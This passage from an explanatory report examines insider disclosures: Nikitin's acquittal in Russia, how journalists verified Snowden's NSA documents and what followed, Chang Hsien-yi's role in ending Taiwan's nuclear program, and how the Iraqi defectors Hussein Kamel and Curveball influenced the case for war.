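Some Russian media said Nikitin had escaped through a "hole in the law". Gauslaa (2000) replied that he would have won even under the later rules, because the law still protected environmental information and the charges went beyond its categories of secrets. That may be right, but the Supreme Court relied mainly on the missing list, and Gauslaa conceded that this reason would not have applied to a later disclosure. The ruling therefore firmly rejected secret and retroactive law, but it gave less protection to anyone who disclosed similar facts after November 1995.

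### Why did Nikitin win when others lost?

Nikitin had several advantages besides the legal gap. The report was public, so anyone could compare it with published books. Bellona kept campaigning and had its own legal adviser on the case, and Nikitin's Russian lawyers were excellent. Western governments also had an interest in the case because they were funding nuclear safety in the region. Norway had granted more than $50 million for this work since 1994, and the European Union was also contributing.

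Two other Russian treason cases help to test these explanations. Grigory Pasko, an officer and journalist on the Pacific Fleet's newspaper, had given Japanese journalists video of the fleet illegally dumping nuclear waste, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's nuclear whistleblower lands back in court*. The FSB arrested him in November 1997. In July 1999 a military court cleared him of treason but convicted him of abuse of office, and he went free under an amnesty after 20 months in jail. Both sides appealed. In December 2001 a second trial ended in a treason conviction and a four-year sentence, over notes from a naval meeting that he supposedly meant to pass to a Japanese journalist. He was paroled in January 2003.

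Igor Sutyagin, an arms researcher at a Moscow institute, had no security clearance, so he was not an insider as this report uses the term. The FSB arrested him in October 1999 for selling information about Russian weapons to a British company that the agency called a front for American intelligence. He said all the information came from newspapers and other open sources. In April 2004 a Moscow court sentenced him to 15 years for treason. The jurors did not have to decide whether the information was secret. He signed an admission of guilt, which he later disowned, and was freed in July 2010 in the same spy exchange as Sergei Skripal. He then went to Britain.

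Pasko was convicted even though he, like Nikitin, had disclosed nuclear waste problems and had foreign supporters, and one of Nikitin's lawyers, Ivan Pavlov, helped defend him. Those factors probably don't explain Nikitin's acquittal on their own. Unlike Nikitin, Pasko was still in uniform, a military court tried him, and his alleged offense took place after Yeltsin had published the list of secrets. Sutyagin's alleged offense also came after the list was published, and his subject was weapons rather than pollution. His conviction shows that a defense based on the use of public sources works only if the court is willing to consider it.

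Western money probably helped less than publicity, since it was already arriving when the FSB raided Bellona and did not prevent the arrest. Politics also made the outcome less certain. Analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that the general who ran the St. Petersburg FSB in 1996, an associate of Vladimir Putin, was probably the driving force behind the case. Putin was president by the time of the last two rulings, and Nikitin still won both. The missing list and judges prepared to enforce the constitution seem to have mattered most, while the campaign kept the case in public view in the meantime. Three cases are too few to separate these causes confidently.

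### The cleanup, Bellona and Nikitin since 2000

Bellona's president, Frederic Hauge, said the case delayed the cleanup. *Northern Fleet reducing* (Nilsen, 2002) reported that by 2002 the number of nuclear submarines in service had halved in six years and the removal of fuel from old ones was speeding up, but waste storage was still unsafe. Norway paid for work at Andreyeva Bay, and ships began removing spent fuel from the site in 2017.

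Nikitin's *Russian Northern Fleet* (1996) gave donors a detailed public account of where the waste was, but Bellona is too generous when it credits the report, in its introduction to the online edition, with the safe disposal of nearly 200 submarines. Norway adopted its plan for nuclear safety in the region in 1994, two years before the report, and American money for dismantling missile submarines came from an arms reduction program. Norway suspended most of this cooperation after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Bellona has since warned that the system for managing Russia's nuclear legacy "is crumbling".

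Nikitin set up an environmental rights center in St. Petersburg that gave legal advice and taught other lawyers the methods that had worked in his case, according to Dabelko's account of Nikitin's visit to a Washington research institute in 2000. In 2002, Nikitin's legal challenge also led the Constitutional Court to restrict the reopening of acquittals.

Russia later used other means to stop this kind of work. The authorities labeled Bellona's Murmansk organization a "foreign agent" in 2015 and its St. Petersburg center one in 2017. In April 2023 the prosecutor general declared the Bellona Foundation "undesirable", which banned it from Russia. The rulings in Nikitin's favor still stand, but prosecutors can now charge Russians for working with Bellona without relying on a secret decree. Nikitin, now 74, continued to write about Russian nuclear safety for Bellona after the invasion of Ukraine.

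## How were Edward Snowden's documents checked, and what followed?

Edward Snowden gave journalists thousands of documents that no outsider had seen, whereas Nikitin could cite published books for much of what he had written. The documents were mostly about surveillance programs Snowden had not worked on. The reporters therefore depended less on his word than Vanunu's or Pasechnik's questioners had. They had to confirm that the documents were genuine and then interpret them, and interpreting them proved harder.

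### A systems administrator's access

Snowden, born in 1983, joined the CIA in 2006 as a communications technician and served in Geneva. In 2009 he left to work at NSA sites as a contractor, and in 2012 his employer, Dell, moved him to the NSA's center in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), his duties there included moving large numbers of files between internal servers, so his heavy copying did not raise suspicion.

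The committee dates Snowden's first mass downloads to 12 July 2012. He began with ordinary tools for copying web pages in bulk, then searched colleagues' personal network drives and used some colleagues' login credentials. One of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking "an army of co-workers". A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but Snowden's explanation fitted his job.

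In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as a cyber defense analyst. He later said he took the job to gather more evidence. It gave him access to more documents, but he could not remove files from his new desk, so he had to drive twenty minutes back to his old one after hours.

Compartments had limited Vanunu mostly to one plant. They work less well against computer administrators, who may be able to reach files from many programs without belonging to any of them.

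### Phone records and PRISM

The first program that Snowden's documents exposed collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. A secret court had ordered a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records, for three months, of all calls on its network with at least one end in the United States. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that everyone's records were relevant because investigators might later need to search them for a suspect's contacts.

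The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst started from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism and could look up its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each person had 40 different contacts, the third step alone would reach 64,000 people.

PRISM collected the content of emails, chats, stored files and other communications from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Its legal basis was section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. This section lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, under general rules that a court approves each year. The system also takes in messages that Americans send to a target.

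### From "Cincinnatus" to Hong Kong

In December 2012 Snowden wrote to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist for *The Guardian*, under the name "Cincinnatus" and asked him to set up encrypted email. Greenwald found the software a nuisance and put it off. In January Snowden contacted Laura Poitras instead, a documentary filmmaker who already used encryption. She consulted Barton Gellman, who reported the story for *The Washington Post*, and she later brought in Greenwald.

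Gellman's direct contact with Snowden began on 16 May 2013. Snowden wanted the *Post* to guarantee it would publish all 41 slides of a PRISM presentation within 72 hours, along with an encrypted code he could use to prove he was the source. The paper would not promise this and, by Gellman's account, Snowden then turned to Greenwald.

By then Snowden was preparing to leave. On 15 May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Greenwald and Poitras met him at a hotel there on 3 June. Ewen MacAskill, an experienced *Guardian* reporter, travelled with them and joined the interviews the next day.

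*The Guardian* published the Verizon order on 5 June, the day Booz Allen reported its missing employee to NSA security. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* both revealed PRISM on 6 June. Snowden identified himself in a filmed interview on 9 June.

### How the journalists checked him and his files

Greenwald had expected a senior official near the end of a career, but Snowden was 29. Greenwald questioned him for hours on the first day, looking for contradictions. *The Guardian* had sent MacAskill partly because its editors wanted one of their own reporters to assess the source. MacAskill asked Snowden about his upbringing, his jobs and his reasons for leaking, then sent New York the agreed phrase "the Guinness is good", which meant that he believed Snowden.

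Snowden had also supplied his real name, Social Security number and CIA alias, which helped establish who he was but not how senior he had been. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he called himself in the files an NSA special adviser "under corporate cover" and a former CIA "field officer". The committee described his CIA post as entry-level technical support. Any exaggeration of his rank did less damage because the story did not rest on his testimony.

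The documents could be compared with one another, and papers from different parts of the NSA used the same code names for the same systems. The Verizon order bore a judge's signature, a docket number and an expiry date. The PRISM slides carried classification markings and gave the date on which each company's data first became available. A forger would have needed to know the NSA's internal vocabulary and invent a great deal of routine paperwork. But consistency could show only that the files came from the NSA, not that every slide was accurate, since people also simplify and boast in internal presentations.

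Before publishing the phone story, *The Guardian* contacted the White House, the NSA and the Justice Department and invited them to raise specific security concerns. Officials argued with the paper's American editor, Janine Gibson, in a conference call and asked for more time, but did not call the order a fake. They declined to comment publicly, as did Verizon. Officials also urged the *Post* not to name the PRISM companies. Gellman named them because he thought it would make the program "real to Americans", though the paper at first printed only a few of the slides.

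These conversations were probably the best test of the documents, because officials who ask a newspaper to leave out a company's name imply that the name is correct. In Vanunu's case, Israel had told *The Sunday Times* only that he once worked at Dimona.

### What "direct access" meant

One PRISM slide described "collection directly from the servers" of the nine companies. *The Guardian* reported that the NSA had "direct access" to their systems, and the *Post* reported that the NSA and the FBI were tapping straight into their central servers. Many readers took this to mean that analysts could browse anyone's email whenever they liked. The companies immediately denied it. Google said it had not joined any program that gave the government direct access to its servers.

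The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, described the actual procedure in 2014. An NSA analyst chooses a "selector", such as an email address, that appears to belong to a foreigner abroad. The FBI sends it to the company, which must by law hand over the messages to and from that selector, and the NSA receives them through the FBI. The companies therefore kept control of their servers. Yahoo had challenged an earlier version of these demands before the secret surveillance court in 2008 and lost.

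The phrase "directly from the servers" was easy to misread. The slide that contained it contrasted PRISM with "upstream" collection, which takes data from the cables that carry internet traffic. To NSA staff, the phrase probably meant only that the data came from companies instead of cables. *The Guardian* published the slide on 8 June to support its wording. The *Post* revised its article within about a day, attributing the claim to the document and removing a statement that the companies took part knowingly. It also cited a second classified report, which described instructions going to equipment at locations the companies controlled.

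Asking the companies before publication had not solved the problem, because their denials appeared alongside the claim and readers couldn't tell how both might be true. Snowden could not settle it with authority because he had not run PRISM. Someone who had worked on the program might have quickly clarified the phrase.

In October 2013 Gellman and the researcher Ashkan Soltani reported that the NSA was also intercepting data, without the companies' knowledge, on private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. This was much closer to what readers had imagined in June. Google, Yahoo and other companies responded by encrypting those links, Gellman wrote in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*.

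### Confirmation, and an earlier denial

Officials confirmed the programs within about a day. On 6 June Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that the Verizon order was a routine renewal of a seven-year-old practice. That evening James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged both the phone records program and PRISM. He said the PRISM stories contained inaccuracies, and he declassified some of the rules for searching phone records.

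Clapper had told Congress otherwise at a public hearing on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier. Wyden already knew about the phone program as a member of the committee, but he could not legally contradict Clapper in public.

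After the disclosures, Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that the answer had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had not thought of the phone program. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a person cannot choose the least untruthful answer about a program he isn't thinking of. Prosecutors never charged him.

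### Did the programs work, and were they legal?

Officials defended the programs by saying that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities around the world. That figure included cases from both PRISM and the phone records program. When senators asked in July 2013 which cases had depended on the phone records, the NSA's deputy director could name only one that came close, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group.

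Two official bodies then examined the evidence with access to classified material. In December 2013, a five-member review group appointed by President Barack Obama, which included a former acting director of the CIA, concluded that the phone program had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary court orders. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it.

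The board viewed PRISM more favorably that July. It found that section 702 had produced valuable intelligence and that the core of the program was lawful, though it had doubts about some searches for Americans' messages. The claim that Snowden exposed illegal surveillance is therefore stronger for phone records than for PRISM.

The leak also made it easier to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. Four months later the published order named a Verizon subsidiary that served the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the ACLU sued within a week. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the phone program, because "relevant" could not sensibly cover everybody's calls. The judges did not decide whether the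 program violated the constitution.

On 2 June 2015 Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a particular number. Under the new system, the NSA repeatedly received records it had no right to, and it suspended the system in 2019. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020, although the administration had asked for its renewal. Congress left PRISM largely intact and renewed section 702 in 2018 and 2024.

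On 2 September 2020, a second appeals court held in Moalin's case that the collection of phone records had broken the surveillance law and may well have been unconstitutional. It upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The judges, who had read the classified file, added that it did not support the impression officials had given of the program's importance in the case, which had been the government's best public example.

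### The case against Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee made the fullest official case against Snowden after a two-year inquiry. On 15 September 2016, just before Oliver Stone's film about Snowden opened, it unanimously adopted its report and released a short unclassified summary. A redacted version of the full review followed in December. The committee had not interviewed Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a future trial, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them.

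The committee's most serious charge was that Snowden had harmed the United States. It found that most of the 1.5 million documents he removed dealt with military and intelligence matters, not privacy, and that the country had lost sources of intelligence that had saved lives because of some disclosures. The government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage. According to the committee's published highlights, a Defense Department review listed 13 high-risk issues, eight of which could endanger American troops if Russia or China had the information.

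How many documents Snowden took is uncertain. His lawyer, Ben Wizner of the ACLU, called the official count "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) and said that officials had counted what Snowden might have had access to. Gellman made the same point by quoting two senior officials. Michael Flynn, who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach, and Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched or might have downloaded. According to the committee's own review, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of the total.

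Even the smaller number of documents did some harm. A badly redacted document in *The New York Times* exposed an operation against al-Qaeda. Gellman thought the disclosures did far more good than damage, but he did not claim they were harmless. In June 2014 Michael Rogers, who had taken over the NSA that year, said some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but he did not think "the sky is falling". In 2015 he described the effect as material. The public cannot assess the claim about lost lives because the evidence is still classified.

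The committee also portrayed Snowden as a disgruntled employee and a habitual liar. In June 2012 he copied a senior executive into an argument with a manager about a faulty software update and received a reprimand. The mass downloads began about two weeks later. Snowden has called Clapper's testimony in March 2013 his "breaking point", but by then he had been collecting documents for eight months and had already written to Greenwald. The committee is right about the timing, so the testimony may have strengthened his decision but cannot have prompted it.

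The reprimand is not a convincing explanation either, because officials told Reuters in 2013 that the downloading began in April 2012, before the argument. The committee's review also quotes a colleague from an earlier posting who remembered Snowden saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, while another recalled that Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission. His motives were probably mixed, and they are hard to separate using secondhand notes of interviews.

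In a reply for The Century Foundation, Gellman examined the summary's six examples of Snowden's alleged dishonesty and judged four false and a fifth hard to believe. The summary accused Snowden of inventing a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's test report and gave the diploma's number. The summary also said Snowden had left Army training with shin splints, not broken legs, but the Army papers Gellman examined recorded stress fractures in both shins.

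The committee's full report softened one accusation without withdrawing it. The summary said that Snowden had "doctored his performance evaluations" at the CIA, whereas the full report described him manipulating the font in the evaluation software. That is close to Gellman's account, in which Snowden demonstrated a security flaw by changing the page's appearance but not its content. Gellman agreed that the sixth charge was true, since Snowden had lied about needing treatment for epilepsy when he left for Hong Kong. Snowden did exaggerate his rank, but several of the committee's other examples do not support a pattern of lying. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden dismissed the full report on Twitter as full of "obvious falsehoods".

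### Did he try internal routes?

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported "clearly problematic programs" to more than ten officials. The House committee found no evidence of this. It did find an April 2013 email in which he asked NSA lawyers whether executive orders ranked equally with statutes. A lawyer replied that executive orders could not override a statute, and Snowden did not write back. A training officer remembered Snowden visiting in June 2012, upset about failing a course on section 702, but did not remember him complaining about surveillance. He contacted the CIA's inspector general once, in 2006, about how managers treated trainees.

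Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The training officer wrote an account of the visit only after Snowden had said publicly that he had contacted oversight staff, according to emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?*, a post on a national security blog. An email search would also miss conversations held in person. But Snowden said in 2014 that he had also written to oversight offices, and he has not produced those messages. He may well have grumbled to colleagues, but there is no good evidence that he formally complained about the programs he later exposed.

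It is disputed whether the rules protected Snowden from retaliation if he complained. The committee argued that a 1998 law let contractors take classified concerns to Congress and that a Defense Department regulation barred retaliation, but it conceded that the 1998 law did not itself explicitly prohibit reprisals. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst quoted by emptywheel, pointed out that the same committee had blocked a 2012 attempt to extend whistleblower protections to intelligence contractors. Snowden also cited what had happened to earlier NSA employees who complained through official channels.

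His complaint would also have gone to people who had already accepted the phone program, since the surveillance court had approved it and the intelligence committees knew of it. Wyden had not accepted it, but he could do little more than ask Clapper a question.

### From a Moscow airport to Russian citizenship

On 14 June 2013 federal prosecutors filed a complaint charging Snowden with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. They made the charges public a week later, and the State Department revoked his passport. On 23 June he flew to Moscow with Sarah Harrison of WikiLeaks.

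The committee wrote that Snowden "fled" to Russia. Gellman wrote that he was trying to reach Ecuador and that Washington trapped him in the Moscow transit area by canceling his passport. Snowden says the government waited until he had left Hong Kong to cancel it, while American officials said they had canceled it the day before he left. He had a seat on a flight to Havana on 24 June but did not board. He applied for asylum in more than twenty countries, and several, including Norway, replied that he had to be on their territory to apply. Norway had told Vanunu the same thing. Russia granted Snowden temporary asylum on 1 August, after 39 days at the airport.

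His dependence on Moscow has damaged his reputation ever since. The House Intelligence Committee says he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived. Such contact is plausible for any former American spy living there, but it does not show that he handed over documents. The committee's public evidence that he shared secrets was a remark by a Russian member of parliament, and its supporting passages are blacked out. Snowden denies sharing the files with any government.

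Russia gave Snowden permanent residence in 2020, and President Vladimir Putin granted him citizenship on 26 September 2022, during the mobilization for the war in Ukraine. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Rather curious timing'* reported that his lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, said the draft would not apply to Snowden because he had never served in the Russian forces. Snowden took the oath and received a passport that December, according to Interfax's *Snowden gets Russian passport*; RFE/RL later gave the year as 2023, apparently by mistake. Kucherena said Russia's constitution now prevents Snowden's extradition.

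Snowden, now 43, still lives in Moscow, where he married his American partner, Lindsay Mills, in 2017. They have two sons. On 30 October 2026 the Russian news site Lenta.ru quoted Kucherena as saying that Mills and the children were going through the ordinary procedure for Russian citizenship. An American court has ruled that the US government can claim more than $5 million from Snowden's memoir and speeches, because he published and spoke without the official review his contracts required.

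Human rights groups campaigned for a pardon for Snowden in 2016. Members of the House committee wrote to Obama to oppose it, calling Snowden "a criminal", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath*. Obama left office without granting a pardon. President Donald Trump said in August 2020 that he would look at pardoning Snowden, but he did not do so before his first term ended. Tulsi Gabbard had called for the charges to be dropped when she was a member of Congress. She became director of national intelligence in 2025 after telling senators that she would not press Snowden's case in the job.

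Arab News' *US whistleblower Snowden gets a Russian passport* (2022) reported that when Snowden became a Russian citizen, the White House said the matter was still a criminal investigation. There has been no obvious move toward a pardon or a trial in 2026. Snowden has said he would not get a fair trial because US law would not let him argue to a jury that his disclosures served the public.

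## When did an insider end a weapons program, and when did one mislead?

Israel kept its nuclear weapons after Vanunu's disclosure, and Pasechnik's evidence was only one of several reasons why Yeltsin banned biological weapons. Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese nuclear engineer, had a more direct effect. He fled to the United States in January 1988, and within months Taiwan gave up the equipment it would have needed to make a bomb. Two Iraqi defectors also influenced governments. American leaders repeated only part of what Hussein Kamel had revealed, and they based their 2003 case for war partly on the claims of a man code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

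### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's bomb program

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Two years later Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's authoritarian president, started a secret project in response, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a 2025 CNN article based on an interview with Chang. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) explained that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, too quickly for Beijing or Washington to stop it. It did not plan to stockpile bombs. Much of the work took place at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which officials presented as a civilian laboratory.

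Professor Wu Ta-you, an adviser, talked Chiang out of a 1967 Defense Ministry plan to produce plutonium, and some in the military later called Wu a traitor for it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. The ministry did not give up its nuclear ambitions.

American officials suspected the program long before Chang told them about it. In January 1977 American and IAEA inspectors visited the institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit port in the research reactor's fuel pond. Washington demanded that the institute redirect its research toward generating power, and Taiwan agreed. The next year a US team found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Chiang's son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, then promised that Taiwan had "no intention whatsoever" of developing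 nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, but the work continued.

Chang had joined the project as an army captain and trained in the United States, where the CIA first telephoned him in 1969 or 1970 and invited him to lunch. He declined. By 1980 he was leading the development of computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions, and when the agency approached him again, he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test. From 1984 he met a case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions and handed over photographs of documents. By this report's definitions, he was a spy for four years and became a defector only when he left.

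He told Cheung that he feared China would attack if Taiwan got the bomb, and that the Chernobyl disaster had strengthened his resolve. In an earlier interview with the Taipei Times (2017), he said he had worried about "ambitious politicians" of any party, including military strongmen.

By January 1988 Chang's information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could probably have traced it to him. Farley wrote that a prosecution would have embarrassed both governments. The CIA therefore arranged a work visa and a new passport through a US-registered company. Chang flew from Kaohsiung to Seattle via Hong Kong, and his wife traveled through Japan, according to the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*.

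### What Washington got from Taiwan

Chiang Ching-kuo died that same month. The Reagan administration used the succession to press the new president, Lee Teng-hui, this time to give up Taiwan's means of making plutonium, not just repeat its promises. By March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant to extract plutonium from used fuel and had shut down a reactor, the Los Angeles Times reported, citing *The New York Times*. The reactor was almost certainly Taiwan's research reactor, since the US secrecy appeals panel, ISCAP (2014), lists a State Department paper from that month on decommissioning it. The Los Angeles Times described the reactor as Taiwan's largest civilian one, but the research reactor was much smaller.

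American specialists also dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of used fuel and the heavy water the reactor needed to run. Not all of this resulted from Chang's departure. ISCAP's list includes a 1986 paper on the reactor's used fuel and a draft agreement on moving fuel dated 7 January 1988, so the two governments were probably already negotiating the fuel's removal. By late 1988, according to Farley, the United States no longer had significant concerns about the program.

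David Albright, who co-wrote a book on the program, told Cheung that Chang was the most important informant because he gave Washington "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny". The National Security Archive notes that foreign officials, including West German diplomats, and some members of Taiwan's own elite had also passed on information, and it puts more weight on Taiwan's dependence on the United States. Both points are probably right. That dependence had given Washington leverage since the 1970s, which it had used to obtain promises that Taiwan then broke. Chang's evidence made it much harder for Taiwan to offer another empty promise.

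In March 1988, Taiwan's defense minister announced a warrant for Chang's arrest. The warrant expired in 2000, but Chang, who settled in Idaho, has never gone back to Taiwan.

People in Taiwan are still divided over Chang. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies, told Cheung that Chang was a traitor because the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun, of a government-backed defense institute, thought Taiwan had lost little because precision missiles could now do the job planned for small nuclear weapons. Lo Chih-cheng, a legislator, saw the American intervention as the act of a hegemon but said it was inseparable from Chang's defection. Albright argued that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have cost Taiwan American support.

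Chang's critics also say that he had no right to decide the matter alone. This objection would be stronger if Taiwan had been a democracy, but it was under martial law until 1987, and its rulers never asked the public whether it wanted the bomb. Chang told Cheung that there had been "no betrayal at all".

### What did Hussein Kamel's defection reveal?

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs. On 8 August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and other relatives. In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview for *Time*, Fischer described Kamel as a hard-liner responsible for brutal repression after the 1991 Gulf War. Kamel said he had acted in his country's interests, and he publicly called for Saddam's overthrow.

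UN inspectors did much of the work of exposing Iraq's biological weapons before Kamel fled, although people often credit him with it. The inspectors belonged to UNSCOM, the commission created after the Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Early in 1995 they confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that the country had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

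After Kamel fled, Iraq admitted that it had done that too. It declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate prewar intelligence. Iraq also admitted making more of the nerve agent VX than it had previously declared, and released a large collection of documents.

Iraq seems to have begun this policy change because it expected Kamel to talk. On 21 August, MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported that Baghdad had already withdrawn an ultimatum to UNSCOM and invited its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to visit. Kamel did not meet Ekéus until the evening of 22 August. Iraqi officials claimed that Kamel himself had been hiding the information, an excuse that MEES's *The Political Scene* (1995) found unconvincing.

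The meeting in Amman lasted about three hours. Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed uranium centrifuges at a site it was still concealing. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* also quotes him as saying, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers so that it could restart production.

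The inspectors had reason to be cautious. When one said they had found no traces of the destroyed biological weapons, Kamel gave inconsistent answers about whether Iraq had destroyed them before or after inspections began. He also denied that Iraq had ordered a crash program to build a nuclear bomb in 1990, although the government had admitted it. His central claim also matched the official line. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had assured Ekéus that month that all the banned weapons were gone, according to the Middle East Quarterly's *Rolf Ekéus*.

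UNSCOM marked the note "sensitive" and did not publish it. In an October 2002 speech, Bush cited Kamel's defection as evidence that Iraq concealed weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell did the same at the UN in February 2003. Neither mentioned Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. According to Democracy Now!, *Newsweek* reporter John Barry obtained the note shortly before the invasion and revealed that statement.

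The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Kamel had been largely right. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons soon after the war. The WMD Commission did not blame American agencies for missing decisions that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about. But Kamel had been one of those advisers, and he had told the UN about the destruction in 1995. His statement could not have settled whether Iraq had such weapons in 2002, because it could not show what Iraq had done in the seven years after he left. Leaders who cited his defection as evidence should still have mentioned what he said about the destruction.

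Kamel and his brother returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and relatives killed them within days. A cousin who had defected with them stayed in Jordan and later went into exile in Europe, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq had begun developing mobile laboratories in 1995 to evade inspectors, that it was making biological weapons in them, and that he had worked on the project. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

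American intelligence agencies had previously estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, relying largely on Curveball, they said with "high confidence" in a formal estimate that it did. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones.

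The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question Curveball, saying that he refused to meet Americans and spoke no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, for a medical check on his claim to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the laboratories, and found that he spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. The DIA's human intelligence service could still have looked into his background, but it saw itself as merely a "conduit" for his reports and left the checking to analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later called this a "serious lapse".

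The analysts at the CIA's weapons intelligence center mostly checked whether the laboratories he described were technically possible. The estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically possible, although most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. In December 2002 a CIA memorandum said that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, adding "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote the history of Soviet biological weapons, later found that nobody had built even a mock-up. Even a working copy would have shown only that Iraq could build such a laboratory.

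The estimate attributed its judgment on the laboratories to multiple sources, who were Curveball and three others who had each supplied one report. One of the three retracted his story in October 2003. Another came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, which reappeared in the estimate that October and in Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew of the warning attended the meetings held to check the speech, but did not realize that the information came from this man.

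### Who knew about the doubts?

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true. That autumn a German official told the CIA division chief responsible for Germany that meeting Curveball would be a waste of time because he was "crazy" and might be making things up. The official added that his service would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on but did not think it very important because he assumed the agency had better sources.

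The decisive argument took place at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. One of the chief's subordinates argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She pointed out that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and the analyst's view prevailed.

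The CIA repeatedly asked, without success, for access to Curveball and transcripts of his interviews. On 27 January 2003, its station in Germany advised that using unverifiable information on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration".

The division chief said that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then the director, George Tenet, who telephoned him the night before Powell's speech. Both men denied that he had warned them. The WMD Commission concluded that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but perhaps not in full. It found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts. Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak claims from the speech, gave it on 5 February 2003 and included the mobile laboratories.

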